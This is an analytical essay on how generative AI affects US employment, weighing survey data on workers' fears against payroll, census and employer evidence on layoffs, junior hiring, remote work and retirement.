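RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes it as a new group with more than $500 million to spend on education and training for workers displaced by AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A group that funds retraining has a reason to stress displacement, while companies that sell AI have reasons to play it down, so it is hard to say which way the funding would bias the results.

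### What workers say has happened to them

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed Americans for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon between 30 July and 4 August 2026 (*ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, Dixon, 2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement because of AI.

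Dixon was surprised that so few had lost a job, but 3% of some 160 million employed Americans is nearly 5 million people, several times the total fall in white-collar employment. Both figures could be right if most of the 5 million were replaced or had worked outside white-collar jobs. It seems more likely that the survey overstates the number. Workers often can't know why they were dismissed, and AI has been in the news as a reason for layoffs. A few respondents in any online survey also tick "yes" without reading carefully. Here, 3% of the 1,250 respondents is fewer than 40 people, and about as many said they weren't sure.

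The reported gains look inflated too. Dixon's question gave AI data labellers and AI compliance specialists as examples of new jobs, and 6% would mean nearly 10 million people doing such work. Some respondents may have counted an existing job that now involves AI. The promotions may not be due to AI use, since someone who uses AI well may also be good at other parts of the job.

The survey could also understate losses because it included nobody who was out of work, but unemployment was only 4.1% at the time. Even if half of all unemployed people had lost their jobs to AI, the share for employed and unemployed workers together would rise only from 3% to about 5%. People who had given up looking for work or retired early after losing a job would add to that.

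## Are young workers right to worry more?

Most surveys that compare age groups find more worry among younger workers, but worry drops in middle age rather than earlier. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2026) asked American workers whether they worried that AI would replace their job. The share who did was 23% at ages 18–29, 24% at 30–44, 18% at 45–59 and 14% at 60 and over, so workers under 30 were no more worried than those aged 30–44. The survey included over 12,000 adults with and without jobs, according to Fed Communities (2026), so a wide gap between the two youngest groups would probably have shown up.

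In Gallup's August 2026 poll, workers under 45 were much more worried than older workers, which fits this pattern. The poll puts 25-year-olds and 40-year-olds in the same group, so it can't show which of them worry more. The Reuters poll found little difference by age, perhaps because its question covered the whole household. The Boston Fed found that worry rose in nearly every age group between 2024 and 2025.

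Anthropic reports a clearer difference by career stage in its interviews with 81,000 Claude users. People early in their careers were much more likely than senior people to see AI as a threat to their own job. But Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of respondents, and it often counted people as senior because they ran their own business. Business owners can lose customers to AI but can't be laid off, so part of the difference may be between owners and employees rather than between career stages.

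Heavier use of AI doesn't explain young people's worry. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 20% of workers under 30 had used generative AI in their job in the past month, compared with 31% of those aged 30–44.

### Employment at ages 22 to 25

If worry followed recent changes in employment, it would fall sharply after the mid-twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by β score, using GPT-4's ratings, and divide them into fifths.

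The study's main result is a 19% shortfall in employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs. This figure comes from comparing employment growth since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs with growth in the other three, without adjusting for other differences between the jobs.

Earlier versions of the study reported a shortfall of 13%, with data to July 2025, and then 16%, with data to September 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the latest 19% because they came from a different method. They compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a firm cutting every kind of job would not affect the result. By the simpler method used for the 19% figure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 points in eleven months.

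The within-firm results have also weakened. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the decline in the most exposed fifth at about 11%. They have since added newer data and improved how they match jobs to occupations. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate is now about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has not weakened and is now about 12%. If AI were the cause, we would expect the largest decline in the most exposed jobs, but both estimates are imprecise.

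Older workers show no comparable gap. The difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points at ages 22–25, 5 points at 26–30 and 1 point at 31–34. Among 35–49-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Still, workers in their thirties and early forties are as worried as those in their twenties.

Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The study is therefore compatible with the research that finds no general rise in job losses.

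The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude use to separate tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks where it assists them. Employment of 22–25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each standard deviation of additional automation in an occupation. The difference was about 4% at ages 26–30 and close to zero after 40. Assistance was not linked to lower employment in this way. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but it is still a correlation, and the occupations that people automate most may share other traits that explain it.

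### Fewer hires

The gap comes mainly from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates had both fallen since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, hiring rates fell further in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Layoffs caused by AI would have pushed them up there.

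Government data show a similar pattern across industries. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest up to early 2025. In the most exposed industries, the hiring rate for 22–24-year-olds, counting only hires who were still there at the end of the quarter, fell about 6% relative to other industries. The rate at which existing young staff left barely changed.

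The split is less clear when Meng and Chen also compare young workers with 35–44-year-olds. Hiring then accounts for about 60% of the relative decline if they exclude jobs that begin and end in the same quarter, but only about 20% if they include those jobs. The first figure is more relevant to someone who wants a lasting job.

On this evidence, a 24-year-old programmer with a job is not much more likely to lose it than before. She has more reason to worry about finding her next job, and a student has even more reason to worry about finding a first one. Surveys rarely cover either worry, because their questions about AI and job loss go to people who already have jobs. The Boston Fed's survey misses even more young people because it covers household heads, and 49% of Americans under 30 lived with a parent in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve.

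General questions about finding work come closer to measuring this harm, but they don't mention AI. Auto Remarketing's *Federal Reserve’s annual report on economic well-being of US households shows consistency* reports that 15% of adults under 30 in the Federal Reserve's survey were out of work partly because they couldn't find a job. Mahoning Matters' *Americans' job anxiety just hit a level not seen in years* (2026) reports that 42% of adults of all ages worried about finding or keeping a job, up from 37% a year earlier. Anthropic's interviews included some students, because Claude counted people who mentioned homework as early-career, but Anthropic doesn't report their answers separately. A better survey would ask final-year students how likely they are to find a job in their field within a year, and how likely they would be if AI didn't exist.

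A general hiring slowdown could also hurt young workers in exposed jobs most, even if employers were not avoiding them because of AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes research that makes this objection. Suppose there are 100 analysts and 100 warehouse workers aged 22–25, and 25 in each group turn 26 every year. Employers replace the 25 analysts by hiring new graduates. In the warehouses, 15 of the replacements are existing staff who turn 22, and only 10 are new hires. If every employer cuts hiring by a fifth for reasons unrelated to AI, a year later there will be 95 young analysts and 98 young warehouse workers.

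Meng and Chen's figures give this some support. Compared with other industries, hiring rates in exposed industries did not fall by a larger proportion for young workers than for older ones. But young workers start jobs far more often, so the same proportional slowdown hurts them more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18–21-year-olds, a group in which new hires should matter about equally in exposed and other jobs. The different ages at which people start work are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

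### Other explanations for the gap

Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs was already falling relative to the least exposed fifth before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It had risen by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and brought relative employment roughly back to its starting level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came over more than three years after that. The end of the boom doesn't explain this further fall, so there must have been another cause, though it need not have been AI.

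Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other possible causes by comparing occupations that were alike in one respect at a time. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for 22–25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
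|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points (−25 to −11) | −19 points (−26 to −13) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points (−26 to −10) | −17 points (−25 to −10) |
| Remote work | −15 points (−24 to −6) | −19 points (−28 to −9) |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points (−19 to +1) | −6 points (−21 to +9) |
| All three | −8 points (−19 to +3) | −5 points (−20 to +10) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little AI exposure, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect on a software company that had relied on cheap borrowing. Still, excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly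 smaller.

Education matters much more. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Holding the share of graduates constant at least halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The smaller estimates are better than the larger ones only if graduates' troubles have causes other than AI.

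Their separate results for graduate and non-graduate occupations don't settle this. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which problems specific to graduates can't easily explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. If AI were the cause, we would expect a larger fall in the more exposed graduate jobs.

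### The dispute over remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder from home, so an employer with a remote team has a reason to prefer experienced people. The paper cites research in which software engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18% more feedback, and young and new staff gained the most.

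The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. In a study that measures only AI exposure, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, recorded in résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations one standard deviation above the average for remote work, such as financial analyst, with occupations one standard deviation below it, such as construction carpenter. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in the first group. An equally large gap in AI exposure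 predicted about the same difference. When they analyzed both measures together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also looked at firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. In 2023–2025, these firms hired relatively fewer junior workers than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

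Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. When they considered only AI exposure, each standard deviation of exposure lowered the junior share of hires by 1.1 percentage points by 2025. When they added remote work, the AI effect rose to 1.5 points, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. They also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

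The two teams define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler's main measure uses the seniority of the position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. A 40-year-old who changes careers and starts at the bottom is junior by the first definition only. The samples also differ. People with online résumés are not typical of all workers, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms.

When two measures overlap this much, small errors in either can determine which one appears to matter. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and concluded that they could have mistaken an effect of AI exposure for one of remote work only if exposure had been measured implausibly badly. That is a reasonable defence of their result, but it doesn't explain why the payroll records suggest the opposite.

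The two causes may also be linked. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that adopting remote work led firms to invest more in generative AI skills later. If some firms went remote, then adopted AI and hired fewer juniors because of AI, holding remote work constant would hide part of AI's effect. Remote work probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, but the evidence is too mixed to estimate how much.

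### Smaller gaps in national data

The 19% shortfall may not apply to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP records with the government's large annual American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error.

The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, and ADP shows it growing 7 points slower. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this difference, but young people may also be finding exposed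 jobs with employers outside ADP's sample, for example in a hospital's billing office when they can't get a job at a bank.

Meng and Chen have more recent national figures, from the monthly household survey. They found almost no gap up to June 2025. Between July 2025 and September 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 12% lower than expected, compared with other occupations and with workers aged 30–49. Most of this gap arose because young people's employment rose by about 8% in other occupations but was nearly unchanged in exposed ones.

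The later start fits the spread of more capable AI better than a decline beginning in 2022 does. But the survey would not reliably have detected an earlier gap smaller than about 11%. The result also depends on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of state, month and occupation, the gap shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

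State records collected from employers show a more robust gap. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22–24-year-olds was about 16% lower at the end of 2025 than the same kind of comparison would predict. Meng and Chen found gaps of 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession, both before generative AI. A weak job market alone can evidently reduce young people's employment in these industries by this much.

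This time, though, employment of older workers in exposed industries was level or slightly higher, whereas it fell by about 7% in each of the earlier episodes. Young workers in these industries have therefore been through something like a recession, while their older colleagues have not. A gap this large also doesn't normally appear without a recession. In the periods between 2004 and 2019 that Meng and Chen used for comparison, nearly all the results ranged from an 8% shortfall to a 9% gain.

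Even so, the gap may have more to do with the sector than with AI. Meng and Chen reassigned exposure scores at random among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12% of the reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

### Junior hiring in other countries

Evidence from other countries is mixed. French research that Meng and Chen cite found that employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of their contracts, much as in the United States. Swedish researchers also found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but they don't treat the age difference alone as proof that AI is replacing juniors, because Swedish law gives employers reasons to protect long-serving staff.

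*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes several studies with weaker results. In Germany, AI exposure had no statistically significant link with employment among people aged 20–29 once researchers allowed for remote work and the recession, which they considered the main cause of the decline. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. Even in the United States, another study found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates, though people who miss out on a job aren't always counted as unemployed.

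### What managers would do

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm would need more entry-level work done over the long term. They told a randomly chosen half that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries, and the rest that it required judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for individual customers. The managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

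The average was 3.2 for standardised work, just above the midpoint, and about half a point lower for complex work. Managers evidently consider what a junior employee would do, and a trainee who advises customers is harder to replace than one who updates customer records. But both versions described entry-level work, so the experiment doesn't show whether managers would be more willing to replace a junior employee than an experienced one doing the same tasks.

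Before the experiment, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 6% | 10% |

Managers expected AI to reduce hiring at both levels, though somewhat more for beginners. The figures count firms, so they don't show how many fewer people would be hired. Managers at larger firms were more pessimistic. In the information economy, which includes technology, media and professional services, 43% of firms with at least 100 employees expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI.

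Managers' answers also varied with their firms' revenue. At firms where revenue was falling and managers expected it to fall further, 42% of managers expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 29% at firms where revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may be more eager to save money with AI, or their managers may be blaming AI for some cuts they would have made anyway.

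## Are workers' fears exaggerated, or ahead of the data?

American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, but researchers have found no clear rise in layoffs. Workers may be exaggerating the risk, or the losses they expect may still be to come, since forecasts made in March 2026 run to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues, who collected the forecasts, write that they can't tell which from their data. Their job-loss data end in November 2025 and so barely overlap with the period the forecasts cover.

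According to Brookings, any lasting effect of AI would probably take years to appear in employment data, because the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades. But the workers were asked about the next two years, so a slow effect would also count against their predictions. If AI takes ten years to reshape office work, a clerk who expected to lose her job by 2028 will have foreseen the change but expected it too soon.

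### What a 20% loss would look like

If the average forecast is correct, about 32 million of some 160 million employed Americans will lose their jobs to AI in two years. At a constant monthly rate, that is about 0.93% of workers a month, which would nearly double the usual 1.1% who move from a job into unemployment. Even if half of the displaced workers found new jobs before the next survey or stopped looking for work, the rate would rise by about 40%, enough to notice without comparing occupations.

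Displacement on that scale had not happened by the autumn of 2026. Unemployment was 4.1% in August, and unemployment claims from highly exposed workers in California fell slightly in October. By then, about seven of the 24 months after the March 2026 survey had passed. If AI had displaced almost nobody in those seven months, it would have to displace about 1.3% of workers a month for the remaining 17 to reach 20%, which would more than double the usual flow into unemployment.

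Job losses could still rise suddenly if employers wait until AI agents are reliable and then close whole departments at once. But a forecast that now depends on such a sudden rise is probably too high. The total might also rise by less than these figures suggest, because some losses attributed to AI might have happened anyway. For example, a struggling retailer that would have shut its call centre in 2027 might replace it with a chatbot.

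### How common is ordinary job loss?

The 20% can also be compared with the usual risk of losing a job for any reason, but Hartley and colleagues give inconsistent figures for that risk. They report that 16% of workers lose a job within one year, citing the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a government household survey. If the risk is the same each year and independent of the year before, the two-year rate is 1 − 0.84², or 29%. Yet they write in their conclusion that 20% "slightly exceeds" the two-year rate in the same survey.

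Both statements can be true only if at least three-quarters of the people who lost a job in the second year had also lost one in the first. Otherwise, a 16% yearly rate would produce a two-year rate above 20%. That much repeated job loss seems implausible, so the two figures probably use different definitions, or one is a mistake. The job loss that workers fear from AI is therefore either about two-thirds of ordinary two-year job loss or slightly more than it.

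Older research suggests that dismissals are much rarer than 16% a year. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) uses two long-running American surveys that follow the same people. In one, which covers people over 50 and their spouses, 3.1% of employees lost their job involuntarily within a year. In the other, employers laid off or fired 2.8% of household heads a year. The table extends each figure to two years, on the assumption that the risk stays constant.

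| What counts as losing a job | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss, as cited by Hartley and colleagues | 16% | 29% |
| Moving from work into unemployment, at 1.1% a month | 12% | 23% |
| Losing a job involuntarily, mostly workers over 50 (Hendren) | 3.1% | 6% |
| Being laid off or fired, household heads aged 25–65 (Hendren) | 2.8% | 6% |

The monthly figure includes people who leave work for reasons other than dismissal, and it can count the same seasonal worker every year. Hartley and colleagues don't explain what counts as job loss in the 16% figure, but it presumably covers far more than dismissals. Among Hendren's lower figures, the household-head measure excludes workers whose employer closed or moved away.

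Workers who imagine losing their jobs to AI are probably thinking of being dismissed, so the lower rates, which count dismissals, are the better comparison. Workers expect to lose their jobs to AI alone at more than three times the rate at which employers normally dismiss people for any reason.

### Could the data have detected what workers expect?

The comparison of occupations by Hartley and colleagues can test only the 5-point gap in expectations between the more and less exposed halves of the workforce, not the 20% itself.

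Over 24 months, the monthly estimate adds up to about 3 extra moves into unemployment per 100 workers for every 10 points of predicted AI adoption, with an upper limit of about 9.

To compare those totals with the 5 points, we need to know how far the two halves differ in predicted adoption, which Hartley and colleagues don't report. The average β score across occupations is about 0.3, so a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 between the halves is plausible. The table gives calculations from their published estimates for three possible differences. The last row instead uses their direct comparison of the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, which doesn't require us to assume a difference.

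| Groups compared | Gap in predicted adoption | Extra moves into unemployment per 100 workers over 24 months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves that differ by 0.2 in β | 7 points | 2 (−2 to +6) |
| Halves that differ by 0.3 in β | 10 points | 3 (−2 to +9) |
| Halves that differ by 0.4 in β | 14 points | 4 (−3 to +12) |
| Most and least exposed quarters | Not reported | 5 (−4 to +14) |

Every range includes both zero and the 5 extra points that exposed workers expect.

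These rough totals count moves rather than people, so a worker who loses two jobs appears twice. They also omit anyone who finds a new job within weeks. The estimates apply to the adoption that Hartley and colleagues predict from β. Actual adoption differs more between occupations, and using those larger differences would inflate the totals.

If the true difference were 5 points, the study would have had about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, assuming that the halves differ by 0.3 in β and that the extra losses accumulated steadily after ChatGPT's release. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 8 points over two years.

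Assuming a steady pace since 2022 probably overstates the chance of detecting an effect, because the early chatbots probably displaced few people. The estimate averages three years of data. If extra losses at the expected pace began only in January 2025, they would have affected 11 of the 36 months, and the chance of a significant result would fall below one in ten. The finding of no significant effect is good evidence against mass layoffs up to late 2025, but it is almost no evidence on whether exposed workers are right to expect somewhat more displacement than others.

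### How well do workers predict job loss?

Workers have estimated their chances of losing their jobs in surveys for decades. Their estimates help predict who will lose a job, but they are much too high. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that people who gave higher probabilities were more likely to lose their jobs, even after he controlled for demographic differences known to affect the risk.

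Hendren confirmed this in later data from the same survey of older Americans. The survey asked people for the "percent chance (0–100)" that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. The average answer was 15.7%, five times the 3.1% who actually lost their jobs. If workers overstate the risk from AI by the same factor, their 20% would mean an actual risk of about 4% over two years. This is only an illustration, because the people surveyed were mostly in their fifties and were forecasting a familiar risk between 1992 and 2013. Nobody knows whether workers exaggerate an unfamiliar risk more or less.

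Each additional percentage point in a worker's estimated chance of losing their job was associated with only about 0.08 points more actual risk. Among 100 workers who answered 50%, about three more lost their jobs than among 100 similar workers who answered 10%. The relationship was nearly as strong when Hendren compared the same person's answers in different years, so workers who raised their estimate usually had some reason to.

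*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, found a similar pattern among Australian workers. Each additional percentage point of risk that workers stated was associated with a rise of 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points in their actual risk, and workers overestimated the danger at every level of stated risk. Their average forecast was too high even when all departures were counted, including resignations by workers who may have correctly expected to be dismissed and left first.

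The overestimate also grew during the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis, when Australians' expectations of job loss rose by more than their estimated risk did. Something similar may be happening with AI. Worry about losing a job to AI doubled in the United States between December 2024 and December 2025, and according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), the rise was not confined to any single group of workers. An increase that broad looks more like a response to news about AI than to events in particular workplaces, though that news includes rapid progress in AI.

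If workers' answers about AI predict job loss as well as their answers about ordinary job loss do, the 5-point gap in expectations between the more and less exposed halves corresponds to a difference of 0.4 to 0.9 actual job losses per 100 workers. That estimate is probably too low, because random error weakens the link between one person's answer and their risk but largely cancels out when thousands of answers are averaged. Still, the true gap in job losses could well be smaller than 5 points, and so even harder to detect.

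Two years is also a long time ahead to predict a job loss. Hendren estimates that people get about 80% of the information about a coming job loss in the final year before it, and only about 10% in the year before that. A worker might notice that her team has lost a client or that her manager has stopped discussing next year's budget. Few people who will lose their jobs in early 2028 could have seen such signs in March 2026.

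Workers may not know much about their employers either. In *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* (2025), Lehner, Talesara and Wickard asked unemployed people in Lower Austria about the previous year's layoff rate at their former firm, and checked the answers against official records. Only 52% correctly placed the firm above or below the median, no better than guessing. People from the tenth of firms with the highest layoff rates thought on average that their firm was near the median. The past rate would have been useful to know, because firms that laid off many people one year tended to do so the next.

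This is compatible with Hendren and Stephens, because a worker may know that her own job is insecure without knowing how her firm compares with others. But an accountant's risk of losing her job to AI may depend heavily on whether her employer prefers to cut staff or take on more clients, and the Austrian results suggest that many workers would misjudge this.

### How survey answers inflate small risks

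A survey's average can be too high even if few workers are unduly pessimistic. Suppose 100 workers each face a 3% risk of losing their job. Eighty of them answer 3%, ten answer 0%, and ten who aren't sure answer 50%. The average is 7.4%, more than twice the true risk. Someone who faces a 3% risk can guess at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high, so careless and uncertain answers raise the average. Hendren gives this as one explanation for the fivefold overestimate, alongside real pessimism.

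Workers also tend to answer in round numbers, especially zero. Taken literally, zero means that the worker is certain she will keep her job, but 1.9% of the people who gave that answer in Hendren's data lost their jobs within a year. Hendren therefore treats the answers as noisy signals of what people believe.

Naming AI in the question can raise workers' estimates further. A worker might put her chance of losing her job to AI at 20%, to a recession at 15% and to offshoring at 10%, but put her chance of losing it for any reason at only 15%. But Hendren's respondents overestimated job loss even though their question named no cause.

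Unemployed Australians, by contrast, typically overestimated their chance of finding a suitable job. If American workers do the same, they may worry too much about dismissal and too little about how long they would take to find another job. The length of that search matters more if AI mainly reduces hiring.

### Economists, AI specialists and the public

Economists expect AI to advance quickly but don't expect it to put large numbers of people out of work soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026), economists gave a 61% probability to either moderate or rapid progress in AI. AI specialists gave 62%, the general public 59%, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) 55%. In the rapid scenario, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

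Despite these views, respondents' economic forecasts stayed close to existing trends. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected only a small fall in labour force participation by 2030, in line with an ageing population.

About 70% of Americans tell pollsters that AI will lead to fewer jobs, but when researchers ask the public to forecast labour force participation, the typical answer is close to the economists'. Part of the difference may be that the labour force includes people who are looking for work. If AI displaced 20% of workers and they all found other jobs or kept searching, participation wouldn't fall. These forecasts are therefore evidence against a large, lasting withdrawal from work, but they don't directly contradict workers who expect to lose their current jobs.

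### What employers expect

Employers are better placed than economists to predict layoffs, since they decide on them. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives in four countries expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, about two-thirds of it through less hiring. That leaves about 0.2% for layoffs and other departures, compared with the 20% that American workers expect in two years.

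The executives were forecasting net employment, so their disagreement with workers is smaller than it appears. A bank could dismiss 5% of its staff because of AI, hire nearly as many engineers, and report a 0.7% fall in employment. But for both forecasts to be right, employers would have to replace nearly everyone they displaced, and very few firms have announced plans to do so. Executives could also be underestimating how many jobs they will cut once AI improves, or be reluctant to admit it.

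German managers are gloomier, and many expect AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff as well as beginners. Before the survey, Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would instead expect to hire more experienced people to supervise AI. Their respondents were familiar with AI, and about two-thirds used it at least several times a week. But a company can hire fewer people and still keep all its current staff.

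Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether employers would plan more cuts if they knew how much AI and other software could do. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they asked German tax advisers what share of the work in four tax occupations a computer could do. They then showed a random group the official estimates, from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency:

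| Occupation | Share of core tasks that existing technology could automate |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

The advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the estimates revised their own upward, especially for clerks and assistants. But they changed neither their plans to hire or dismiss staff nor their job advertisements. They expected higher revenue and profits, but almost no increase in pay.

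In the experiment, employers who learned that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks saw no reason to dismiss the clerk. This seems to be because German rules largely fix the fees that tax advisers charge and clerks are scarce, so a firm whose clerks work faster can take on more clients without cutting its prices. In a business with few extra customers to serve, the same information might have led to dismissals. The experiment also took place before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone.

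### Forecasters underestimated AI, but did they underestimate job loss?

Experts' forecasts of AI progress have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

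Todd scored forecasts about AI, not employment, so the scores don't show that the same experts are underestimating job loss or that workers are right. A tax clerk loses her job to AI only if AI can do her work, her employer adopts it, and the employer then prefers a smaller staff to more clients. A forecaster can therefore be far too cautious about what AI can do and still predict job loss correctly.

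The usual reason to expect a delay between better AI and job losses is that adoption is slow. Todd's evidence weakens this argument somewhat. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July of that year. Spending on AI therefore grew faster than forecast, though revenue doesn't show whether customers were using AI to replace staff.

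Faster progress should still raise estimates of job loss. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts expected substantial economic effects if progress was rapid. An economist who gives rapid progress a 15% chance, and expects AI to displace 10% of workers in that case and 1% otherwise, would forecast 2.35% displacement overall. If Todd's results led her to double the chance of rapid progress to 30%, her forecast would rise to 3.7%, which is a large increase but still far below 20%.

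AI company leaders expect much more disruption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that unemployment could reach 20%. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, contrasts that warning with its own view that the overall effect on employment is likely small. Todd's results are a reason to take Amodei seriously on how soon AI will be able to do a given kind of work, but a much weaker reason to trust him on unemployment, which also depends on customers, employers and governments he doesn't control.

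About half of workers put their own risk of losing their job to AI below 5%. If AI displaces 3% or 4% of workers by March 2028, many of those answers will look reasonable and some will look too low. The exaggeration is mainly among the other half, whose answers average at least 35%. For that average to be accurate, AI would have to displace more than a third of them within two years.

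## Does AI lead older workers to retire earlier?

Fear of losing a job to AI can change what people do even when it is exaggerated. A 62-year-old with a pension who expects AI to take her job can retire instead of looking for another one. If enough older workers did that, AI would shorten careers before it had replaced anyone. There is little sign of this so far. Since ChatGPT's release, older Americans in exposed jobs have become slightly more likely to stop working, but more of them have become unemployed, and the number who say they have retired has barely changed.

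### Reasons for leaving, and for staying

AI could end a career early in three ways. An employer might lay off a 60-year-old because software can do her work. She might leave because she doesn't want to learn to use AI. Or she might expect to lose her job in a few years and choose to retire first.

AI could also make careers longer by taking over tedious work or raising pay. Pizzinelli and Tavares find in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* that older Americans are more likely than younger ones with similar education to have jobs such as judge or manager, where AI is more likely to assist people than to replace them. But older people who lose a job stay unemployed longer and are less likely to switch occupations.

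Workers' reasons for retiring are hard to separate. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 60-year-old program manager who left the software company GitHub in March. She said she wasn't afraid of being replaced and could have learned to use AI, but that it offended her. She was planning to retire anyway, most of the managers above her had left, and her youngest child was about to become too old for the family's health insurance. It is impossible to say how much longer she would have stayed without AI.

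Official surveys ask people whether they are working, looking for work or retired, which only partly reveals why they left:

| What happens to a 60-year-old | Her likely status a year later |
|---|---|
| Her employer lays her off | Unemployed, or retired if she has stopped looking |
| She leaves to avoid learning AI | Retired, or working somewhere that doesn't use it |
| She expects to lose her job and leaves first | Retired |
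| AI makes her job easier and she stays | Employed |

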